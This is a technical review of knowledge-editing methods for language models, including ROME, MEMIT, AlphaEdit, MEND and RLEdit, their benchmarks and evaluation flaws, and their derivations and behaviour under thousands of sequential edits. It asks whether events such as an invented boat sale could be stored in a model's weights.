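# Writing events into a language model's weights by knowledge editing: scale and side effects

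## What it means to store an event in a model's weights

Knowledge editing techniques change a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact, such as who is president of Mexico, while its other answers stay the same. Researchers developed them for short, general facts, to avoid the expense of retraining a model whenever facts change. They have studied editing events less. An event happens once, at a particular time and place, to particular people, and a model that stores thousands of events has to keep them distinct.

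### Where a model can hold information

A language model takes in text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model used in many editing experiments, has 1.5 billion weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the training text better. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, including during conversations.

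Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token the model holds a vector, the hidden state, and layer $l$ updates the state at position $i$ by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP), which works on each position separately. This layer multiplies a vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

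*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposes a hypothesis about how attention and feed-forward layers work together to recall a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT continues with "Seattle". According to the hypothesis, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the Space Needle at the last token of its name, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Much of knowledge editing relies on this hypothesis, because if a fact is stored in a few identifiable matrices, one can try to change it there.

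A model can draw on information held in its prompt, in an external database, or in its weights. In an invented example, Ruth Calder sold a blue rowing boat to Davit Lomidze at the ferry terminal in Oban on 9 May 2023. The simplest way to make a model answer questions about the sale is to put a report of it in the prompt. This works for as long as the report stays in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. Alternatively, a developer can store the report in a database outside the model and have a search program fetch it when a question about Oban comes in. This is called retrieval, and the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the fetched text still has to go into the prompt before the model can use it. The third option is to change the weights so that the model can answer without a report in its prompt.

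In practice, retrieval is a strong alternative to storing events in weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, reports that external stores can be updated in real time and can record precisely where each piece of information came from, both with little computation. Weights provide neither by default, but they allow recall without a search step and without using space in the prompt.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates memory in weights into two forms. One alters the model's original weights, and the other attaches new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. A common attachment is a LoRA adapter, which consists of pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair acts as a correction to one of the model's large weight matrices, which stay frozen. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion,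 by a factor of 10,000.

### Editing a fact and scoring the edit

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, say with Paris. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define the goal through the scope of an edit, meaning all the questions whose answers it ought to change. If $f$ is the original model and the edit assigns the answer $y$ to a question, the edited model $f^*$ should satisfy

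$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

Four measures check how close an editor comes. A test record in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three of them. The edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

Reliability is the share of edits for which the model correctly answers the question as worded in the edit, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Generalization is the share for which it correctly answers a reworded question, for example "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Locality is the share of unrelated questions, such as "When was the clock tower built in London?", that the model answers the same way as before the edit.

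Yao and colleagues introduced portability, which measures whether an edited model also gets the consequences of the edit right. For example, if an edit moves Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should answer that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. Portability also covers reversed questions (from the object back to the subject) and questions that use another name for the subject. Portability scores are far lower than reliability scores. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME, the editor of Meng and colleagues, reached 99% reliability but correctly answered only 51% of the questions requiring a one-step inference, 46% of the reversed questions and 37% of those with an alias. This matters for events because people ask about them in many different ways.

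The usual tests can inflate reliability scores. Editing papers usually test with teacher forcing, which means the tester feeds the model the correct preceding tokens at each step of the answer, even if the model would have produced different ones. A wrong first word therefore cannot cause errors later in the answer. The usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any nonsense that follows. When Yang and colleagues removed these aids and let the edited model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer freely, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across six editors, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

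The methods varied widely around that average. ROME scored 58.5% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added component, scored only 1.2%, largely because the model went on to make false statements after giving the right answer. All six methods had scored above 92% on the customary test, so that test both inflated the scores and failed to distinguish usable methods from nearly useless ones. Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), uses free generation as a core metric.

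### ZsRE and CounterFact

Most editing results come from two test sets. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built one of them, ZsRE, to train programs to pull facts out of sentences. They had crowdworkers write question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?" After quality checks they had 1,192 templates for 120 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Editing researchers later adopted the questions. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each of 10,000 records holds one fact, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact for testing locality.

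Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact specifically for editing. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to write into the model, for example that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. The statements are false because a model might already lean towards a true answer before any edit. Each record also includes paraphrases and neighbourhood prompts, which cover similar subjects that share the old answer. For Curie, such a subject could be another physicist, whose field should remain physics after the edit.

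CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts detect damage that ZsRE misses. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning, its score on ZsRE's unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but its score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. An edit tends to change the model's answers about similar subjects too, and random unrelated questions are seldom about those subjects.

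CounterFact's original scoring counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would actually answer with something else. It scores neighbours with the same kind of comparison, so the model's predictions about them can change a lot and still pass.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem with locality on ZsRE. Testers often compare the edited model's answer with the dataset's answer, although the definition calls for a comparison with the model's own answer before the edit. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of 2,000 sampled locality questions. Its token-by-token score under teacher forcing was nearly as high on the questions it got wrong (37.6%) as on those it got right (40.6%). Fluency explains much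 of this, since the tokens of "Institute of Technology" are easy to guess after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, with no reference answer. Both test sets are still used, for instance in *KLOD* (2026), but a good locality score on either is weak evidence that the rest of the model is intact.

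### Events and cues

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, define an event as a tuple $(t, s, ent, c)$: a time, a place, the entities involved (people, mostly) and a content, meaning what happened. Any combination of these parts can serve as a cue, the portion that a question supplies and from which the model has to recall the rest. Four parts allow fifteen different cues. Here are some questions, on the pattern of their templates, that the boat sale in Oban should answer:

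| Cue | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | What happened at the Oban ferry terminal on 9 May 2023? | Ruth Calder sold Davit Lomidze a blue rowing boat |
| People and content | On what date did Ruth Calder sell Davit Lomidze a boat? | 9 May 2023 |
| Time and person | Where was Davit Lomidze on 9 May 2023? | At the ferry terminal in Oban |
| Place | Who has taken part in events at the Oban ferry terminal? | Calder, Lomidze and anyone from other events there |
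| Person, latest event | Where was Ruth Calder last seen? | In Oban, unless a later event puts her elsewhere |
| Time and place, no match | What happened at the Oban ferry terminal on 10 May 2023? | No known event |

The question about the terminal shows what psychologists call cue overload, where a broad cue fits several events and the model has to list them all without mixing them up. The question about 10 May tests for confabulation, the invention of an event that never took place. The usual test of an edited triple, with one question and one right answer, has no counterpart to either. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, formalize the difference by representing a fact as a single pair of prompt and answer, $[(x, y)]$, and an event as a list of pairs, $[(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_m, y_m)]$.

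Events also overlap more than edited facts usually do, because several events can share a person, place or date. CounterFact has 20,391 subjects for its 21,919 records, so nearly every edit has its own subject. The longer of the two main synthetic books that Huet and colleagues generated for their benchmark contains 196 events but only 37 dates, 35 places and 34 main characters. Each main character appears in almost six events on average, so a name alone does not identify which event to recall. When Huet and colleagues trained such events into a model's weights, the model recalled them well only when the cue matched exactly one event.

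### Episodic memory as a standard

Psychologists call memory for particular events episodic, and memory for general facts semantic. In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) list five properties of episodic memory that they think a long-running AI agent needs. The memory is long-term, so it lasts however much text the model processes afterwards. It is explicit, so the model can answer direct questions about it and reason with it. It is single-shot, meaning it can be formed from one exposure. It is instance-specific, holding the details of one particular boat sale rather than of boat sales in general. It is also contextual, linking what happened to when, where and why, so that these circumstances can serve as cues for recalling what happened.

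They then grade existing methods on each property. Knowledge editing earns one clear pass.

| Property | Text in the prompt | Retrieval | Efficient fine-tuning (such as LoRA) | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Single-shot | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Instance-specific | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Contextual | Yes | No | No | No |

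These grades are judgements from a position paper, not experimental results, and one of them conflicts with the paper's own text. The table marks editing as not single-shot, but in the discussion Pink and colleagues credit editing methods with "learning from a single instance". The discussion seems more accurate for triples. ROME needs only one statement of the new fact, although it processes that statement after each of many snippets of random text so that the edit holds in different contexts. This doesn't establish whether one statement is also enough for an event with a date and place.

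The "no" for context comes from the observation that editing methods work on context-free facts. That is true of triples, but it reflects the inputs researchers have mostly chosen and does not prove that weights cannot store richer information. A date or a place is information like any other, so an editor that accepts longer descriptions could at least try to write it.

The question is whether one can write thousands of distinct events, many with dates, places and people in common, into a model once each, so that the model can later recall each event from any sufficient cue, in any wording, with no account of it in the prompt. This must leave the model's general knowledge, its ability to reason and its answers about neighbouring events unchanged. For example, writing the sale in Oban must not change what the model answers about what Ruth Calder did in June. Most large-scale experiments have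 tested only short, isolated facts in models with fewer than 15 billion weights, so success in them does not establish whether events can be stored this way.

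## How a single edit is written

To make a language model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor has to determine which weights to change and by how much. The most widely studied editors use a procedure called locate-then-edit. They pick one or a few feed-forward layers, represent the new fact as a pair of vectors, and use a formula to find the weight change that links the two. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all work this way, and differ mainly in how they balance the new fact against what the layer already stores. All three take fact triples as input, so an event has to be expressed in that form before they can write it.

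### The layer as a store of keys and values

In designing ROME, Meng and colleagues treated the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The matrix maps an input vector, the key $k$, to an output vector, the value $v = Wk$. The key represents the subject of the input text, for example the Space Needle, and the value represents the information retrieved about that subject.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, a good memory is a matrix $W$ that minimizes the total squared error between $WK$ and $V$. Training fits the matrix to predict text, not to minimize this error, so the editing formulas rely on the assumption that training ends up near the same solution.

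In this picture, edits have side effects because the same matrix multiplies every key. A change that gives one key a new value also shifts the values of other keys, unless those keys are at right angles to the change.

### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, and the model usually loses the answer. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise on "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state $h$ to its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that state is the amount of probability that this brings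 back for the right answer $o$:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, clean } h}[o] - P_{\text{noise}}[o]$$

Across 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

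Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had its effect, which suggests that these states contribute to recall through the feed-forward layers above them. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model.

### The key and the target value

ROME gets the key by running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and taking the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token. This vector depends somewhat on the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens.

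GPT-style models read from left to right, so the vector cannot reflect anything that comes after the name. The key therefore identifies the Space Needle but not the question about its location. Every fact about the tower has the same key. Likewise, all the events in Ruth Calder's life would share one key if an editor wrote them under her name.

The value has to carry the rest. ROME searches for a vector $z$ that, if it replaced the layer's output at the end of the name, would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris". It minimizes

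$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{z}\left[\cdot \mid p'\right] \,\|\, P\left[\cdot \mid p'\right]\right)$$

where $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt and the $x_j$ are the random snippets. The first term is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", with and without the substitution, so that the tower remains a tower. In this objective, that one short prompt is all that protects the subject's other properties.

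ROME solves this by gradient descent, adjusting $z$ in small steps while keeping the model's weights fixed. The result is the target value $v_*$.

An edit made this way works in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit because it has a different subject and key. This helps explain ROME's weak scores on reversed questions. Similarly, an edit written under Ruth Calder's name doesn't directly change the answer to a question that mentions only the ferry terminal in Oban.

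### Solving for the weight change

ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly. Among all the matrices that satisfy this, it takes the one with the smallest total error on the old pairs:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution takes a few lines. By assumption the original matrix already minimizes the error, so $WKK^T = VK^T$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, which here is a vector, gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

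$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the residual, the target value minus the value the layer currently outputs. The weight change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix.

The matrix $C$ holds the second moments of the old keys, which measure how large the keys' components are along each direction in key space. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys the model produces when it processes a sample of Wikipedia.

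A case with two dimensions shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key is its own value, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ would arise if the layer had met the key $(1,0)$ four times and the key $(0,1)$ once. At present the new key produces $(1,1)$, so the residual is $(0,2)$. Multiplying the key by $C^{-1}$ gives $(0.25, 1)$, whose product with the key is 1.25. So $\Lambda = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$, and the update is

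$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit succeeds because the new matrix turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,3)$, but it also changes the outputs for the old keys. The often-used key $(1,0)$ now produces $(1, 0.4)$, a shift of 0.4, and the rarely used key $(0,1)$ produces $(0, 2.6)$, a shift of 1.6.

This solution has the smallest possible squared error on the old keys. The two numbers in the bottom row, $a$ and $b$, must add up to 2 for the edit to succeed. The squared error is $4a^2 + b^2$, because the first key counts four times. Splitting the change evenly, with $a = b = 1$, gives an error of 5. ROME's split, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.6$, gives 3.2.

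ROME therefore puts most of the change in directions that keys from the Wikipedia sample rarely use. This keeps the average damage low, but information stored in those directions is damaged more. A private sale of a rowing boat will not be in the sample, so if that event was written into the model earlier, $C$ gives it no specific protection. A test of common facts could easily miss this damage.

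### One objective with two coefficients

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write many together. MEMIT drops the requirement of an exact fit and minimizes the error on the new pairs plus the error on the old ones. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, their target values as the columns of $V_1$, and the residuals $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the weight change is

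$$\Delta = RK_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^T\right]$$

The expectation is the average of $kk^T$ over sampled text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the old keys are weighted relative to the new ones. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, on the reasoning that smaller changes do less harm. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first uses gradient descent to find the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the end of the subject's name. It then makes a change to layer 3 that is meant to cover one sixth of the distance to that state. Because this change alters the inputs to the layers above, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4, where the change is meant to cover one fifth of the remaining distance. It continues this way up to layer 8, where the change is meant to cover all the distance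 that is left.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present in *AlphaEdit*, gives priority to the old facts. It collects keys for 100,000 triples from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and looks for directions that none of them uses, known as the null space. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ with an eigenvalue of zero span this space. If they are the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$ removes everything else from a weight change. Then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and every key in the sample keeps exactly its old value. For a first batch of edits, the change is

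$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\left(K_1K_1^TP + I\right)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from a ridge term, which penalizes large changes. Later batches add a term that protects the keys of earlier edits.

These look like three separate inventions, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that they are cases of one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = \lambda_1\left\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\right\|^2 + \lambda_2\left\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\right\|^2$$

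Here $V_0$ holds the old values. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ is the weight on getting the new facts right and $\lambda_2$ the weight on keeping the old ones. The solution is

$$\Delta^* = \lambda_1RK_1^T\left(\lambda_1K_1K_1^T + \lambda_2K_0K_0^T\right)^{-1}$$

With finite coefficients this is MEMIT's formula. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new facts have to fit exactly, and for a single fact the result is ROME. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the change has to stay in the null space of the old keys. Adding a small ridge term to that limit gives AlphaEdit's form. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the answer, as the two-dimensional example shows:

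| Coefficients | New key $(1,1)$ produces | Shift of $(1,0)$ | Shift of $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ | $(1, 2.11)$ | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| $\lambda_1 = 10\,\lambda_2$ | $(1, 2.85)$ | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| $\lambda_1 \to \infty$ (ROME) | $(1, 3)$ | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| $\lambda_2 \to \infty$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |

At equal weights, the edit gets little more than halfway to its target of 3. The rarely used key shifts four times as far as the other at every ratio. In the last row, the edit changes nothing because the old keys use both directions and leave no null space to write in.

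Real layers pose the same problem because their eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. If the cutoff in the example were 2, the second direction would count as free. Before the ridge term is added, the update would then leave $(1,0)$ untouched and shift $(0,1)$ by 2, further than ROME does. AlphaEdit's guarantee is exact for a true null space, but with a cutoff it becomes a stricter version of ROME's preference for rarely used directions.

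The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They add that it depends on the editor having found the right key for the subject. They reproduced the original success rates, but after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the score on neighbourhood prompts, which test facts about similar subjects, had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%. On Llama 3.2 1B, which the original experiments did not include, it fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

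### Fine-tuning and learned editors

Ordinary training can also produce the weight change for an edit. Fine-tuning computes the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to make the new answer more likely, and takes several steps in that direction. Constrained fine-tuning also limits how far any single weight may move. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) writes this limit as $\|\theta - \theta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ at each step, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after, and the norm is the largest change to any weight.

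Meng and colleagues compared ROME with both kinds of fine-tuning and with MEND, an editor that is itself a trained network. They made one CounterFact edit at a time on GPT-2 XL. The scores are percentages and use CounterFact's original comparison of probabilities.

| Editor | Edited wording | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
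| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The limit on weight changes protects the neighbours, but the edit then fails on half of the rewordings. It is also inconsistent in generated text. After constrained fine-tuning on the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote in one continuation that he helped to develop vaccines and in another that he discovered radium. After the ROME edit, it credited him with the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the two methods for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

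Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, designed MEND to learn how to correct the fine-tuning gradient. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix the gradient has $d^2$ entries, about 100 million when $d$ is 10,000, which is too many to feed into a small network. But the gradient from one token is a rank-one matrix $\delta u^T$, where $u$ is the vector entering the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. MEND's networks take in just these two vectors, $2d$ numbers, and return adjusted versions $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edited matrix is

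$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. This has the same shape as ROME's update. In both, a column vector multiplies a row vector derived from the key. ROME computes the row by formula from $C$, and MEND learns it from examples.

Each training example for MEND contains an edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated question. MEND's networks produce a weight change from the edit. The training loss is higher when the edited model gives the right answer to the rewording a lower probability, and when its predictions on the unrelated question have changed more. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion weights, and each edit afterwards is fast.

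MEND's results depend heavily on what this training rewards. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, its score on rewordings rose to 97.0%, but its score on neighbours fell to 5.5%. The neighbour score probably fell because MEND's training, like ZsRE's locality test, uses randomly chosen, unrelated questions. The loss also contains no questions about an edit's consequences. *PropMEND* (2025), which extends MEND so that models infer such consequences, describes the structure of MEND's losses as a major limitation.

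MEND handles several edits at once by adding up their weight changes, which can partly cancel. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, replaced the sum with a least-squares problem in an editor called MALMEN. For each key $u_j$ they compute the shift in value $d_j$ that its own weight change would cause. They then look for one change $S$ that comes close to producing all of these shifts. With the keys as the columns of $U$ and the shifts as the columns of $D$,

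$$S^* = DU^T\left(UU^T + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

MALMEN uses MEMIT's formula with a multiple of the identity matrix in place of $C_0$. It therefore penalizes changes equally in all directions, regardless of how often the old keys use them. Protection for old knowledge has to come from the trained network that proposes the changes.

Another weakness of learned editors is that they train on one fixed set of weights, which every edit then changes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that these editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. Their editor, RLEdit, trains on whole sequences of edits by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to increase a numerical reward. At each step, the network receives the gradient for a new fact, computed on the model with all earlier edits applied, and outputs a weight change. The reward is higher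 when the new fact and the last few facts are correct, when unrelated predictions stay the same, and when the change is small. Li and colleagues report that RLEdit still performed well after more than 20,000 edits, each taking 0.17 seconds.

All of these editors learned from short facts. An editor for events would need a training set of events, with questions that test each part of an event.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

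Locate-then-edit is named for the idea of editing a fact where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence for this idea. Averaged over many facts, edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best to rewordings around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified.

Hase and colleagues tested the idea fact by fact, using 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact and found that many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible.

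Edits did not work better at layers where tracing finds the fact, though they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

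The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds because much of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer tested and the others, where ROME averaged above 96%. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on prompts about neighbouring subjects, used the GPT-2 XL model or the ZsRE dataset, or edited by constrained fine-tuning, so the main finding doesn't depend on ROME's high success rate.

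They also changed the task in ways that might strengthen its link with tracing. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer with noise added to the subject's name, as in causal tracing. Only the last task showed a clear link, and there the tracing results explained about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where a model carries information as it reads a prompt, which is a separate question from where an edit would best change its answer. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject is important, a finding that every editor in the ROME family relies on.

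Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, cast doubt on these locations. They repeated causal tracing on 1,207 facts but put the noise on the words for the relation, such as "is located in", instead of on the subject. They found that higher feed-forward layers, and attention in the middle and upper layers, mattered most. On GPT-J, ROME edits made from the relation's side scored 100% when tested on the relation but only 31% when tested on the entity, although both tests concerned the same facts. Edits made from the entity's side transferred much better, scoring 91% when tested on the relation.

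In line with these findings, Liu and colleagues, following earlier work, edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B for every fact and don't search for where each one is stored. Choosing good layers for a model matters a great deal, but tracing each fact adds almost nothing. The right layers for events are less certain because these experiments used only short factual prompts. If tracing the subject of a simple triple leads to different layers than tracing its relation, tracing the person, place and date of an event may well lead to different layers too.

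## What happens when thousands of edits accumulate

Events arrive over months and years, so a model that kept them in its weights would need thousands of separate writes. Early editors could write thousands of facts at once but ruined the model when they wrote them one at a time. On the usual metrics, newer methods have largely closed this gap for short facts. But when the model has to answer in its own words after a run of more than a thousand edits, AlphaEdit gets only about 69% of them right, and a simple retrieval system does better.

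### One large batch or many small updates

Batch editing computes one weight change for many facts. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write up to 10,000 facts this way. A batch formula can balance the new facts against each other because it has all their keys and target values. Sequential editing applies each change to a model that earlier edits have altered. The editor computes each update without the facts still to come and, unless it keeps a record, without those it has already written.

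*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT on long sequences of edits and found two phases of forgetting. The model first gradually lost earlier edits and some of its general abilities, then abruptly lost nearly everything. Liu and colleagues, who showed that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit share one objective, cite the benchmark study *WikiBigEdit* (2025) as evidence that editors that don't account for past edits typically degrade after a few hundred edits.

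They also compared batch and sequential editing on Llama 3 8B, using 10,000 CounterFact facts. With one fact per update, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. Edit success fell sharply, as did the model's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative, an easy task for a working model. With all 10,000 facts in one batch, the model still worked.

The number of edits alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is, because many experiments apply edits in groups. For example, 20,000 edits in groups of 100 require only 200 updates. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, regard 8,000 single edits as a harder test than the 400 groups of 20 or 80 groups of 100 that earlier papers used. A personal assistant that stored each event as it happened would have to make single edits, which is the harder case.

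### Why the weights drift

Liu and colleagues trace the difference to what an editor does about past edits. Let $r_j$ be the shift in value that fact $j$ needs, measured from the original weights $W_0$, and let $\Delta_j$ be the total weight change after $j$ edits. They derive an update that gives the same weights as a batch at every step:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\left(r_{j+1} - \Delta_j k_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^T A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1 k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$$

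The matrix $A$ starts as $\lambda_2K_0K_0^T$, which covers the old keys, and each new edit updates $A$ with its key. The coefficients are the same as in the shared objective.

The rule follows from the batch solution, which satisfies $\Delta_jA_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i \le j} r_ik_i^T$. One more fact adds $\lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ to the right-hand side, so

$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$$

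Replacing $A_j$ with $A_{j+1} - \lambda_1k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ and multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ gives the update.

Two parts of this rule account for earlier edits. The matrix $A$ contains every earlier key, which steers the new change away from directions that earlier edits use. The term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is the shift that earlier edits already cause for the new key, and subtracting it leaves only the shift that is still needed. AlphaEdit and versions of MEMIT that protect past edits include the earlier keys but omit the subtraction. The original MEMIT, applied repeatedly, omits both.

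Liu and colleagues then bound how large the edited matrix can become after $t$ edits. They measure its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\|W_t\|_F \le \|W_0\|_F + \begin{cases} \dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\;t & \text{past edits ignored} \\[2ex] \dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t) & \text{past keys protected} \\[2ex] \dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha} & \text{batch-equivalent} \end{cases}$$

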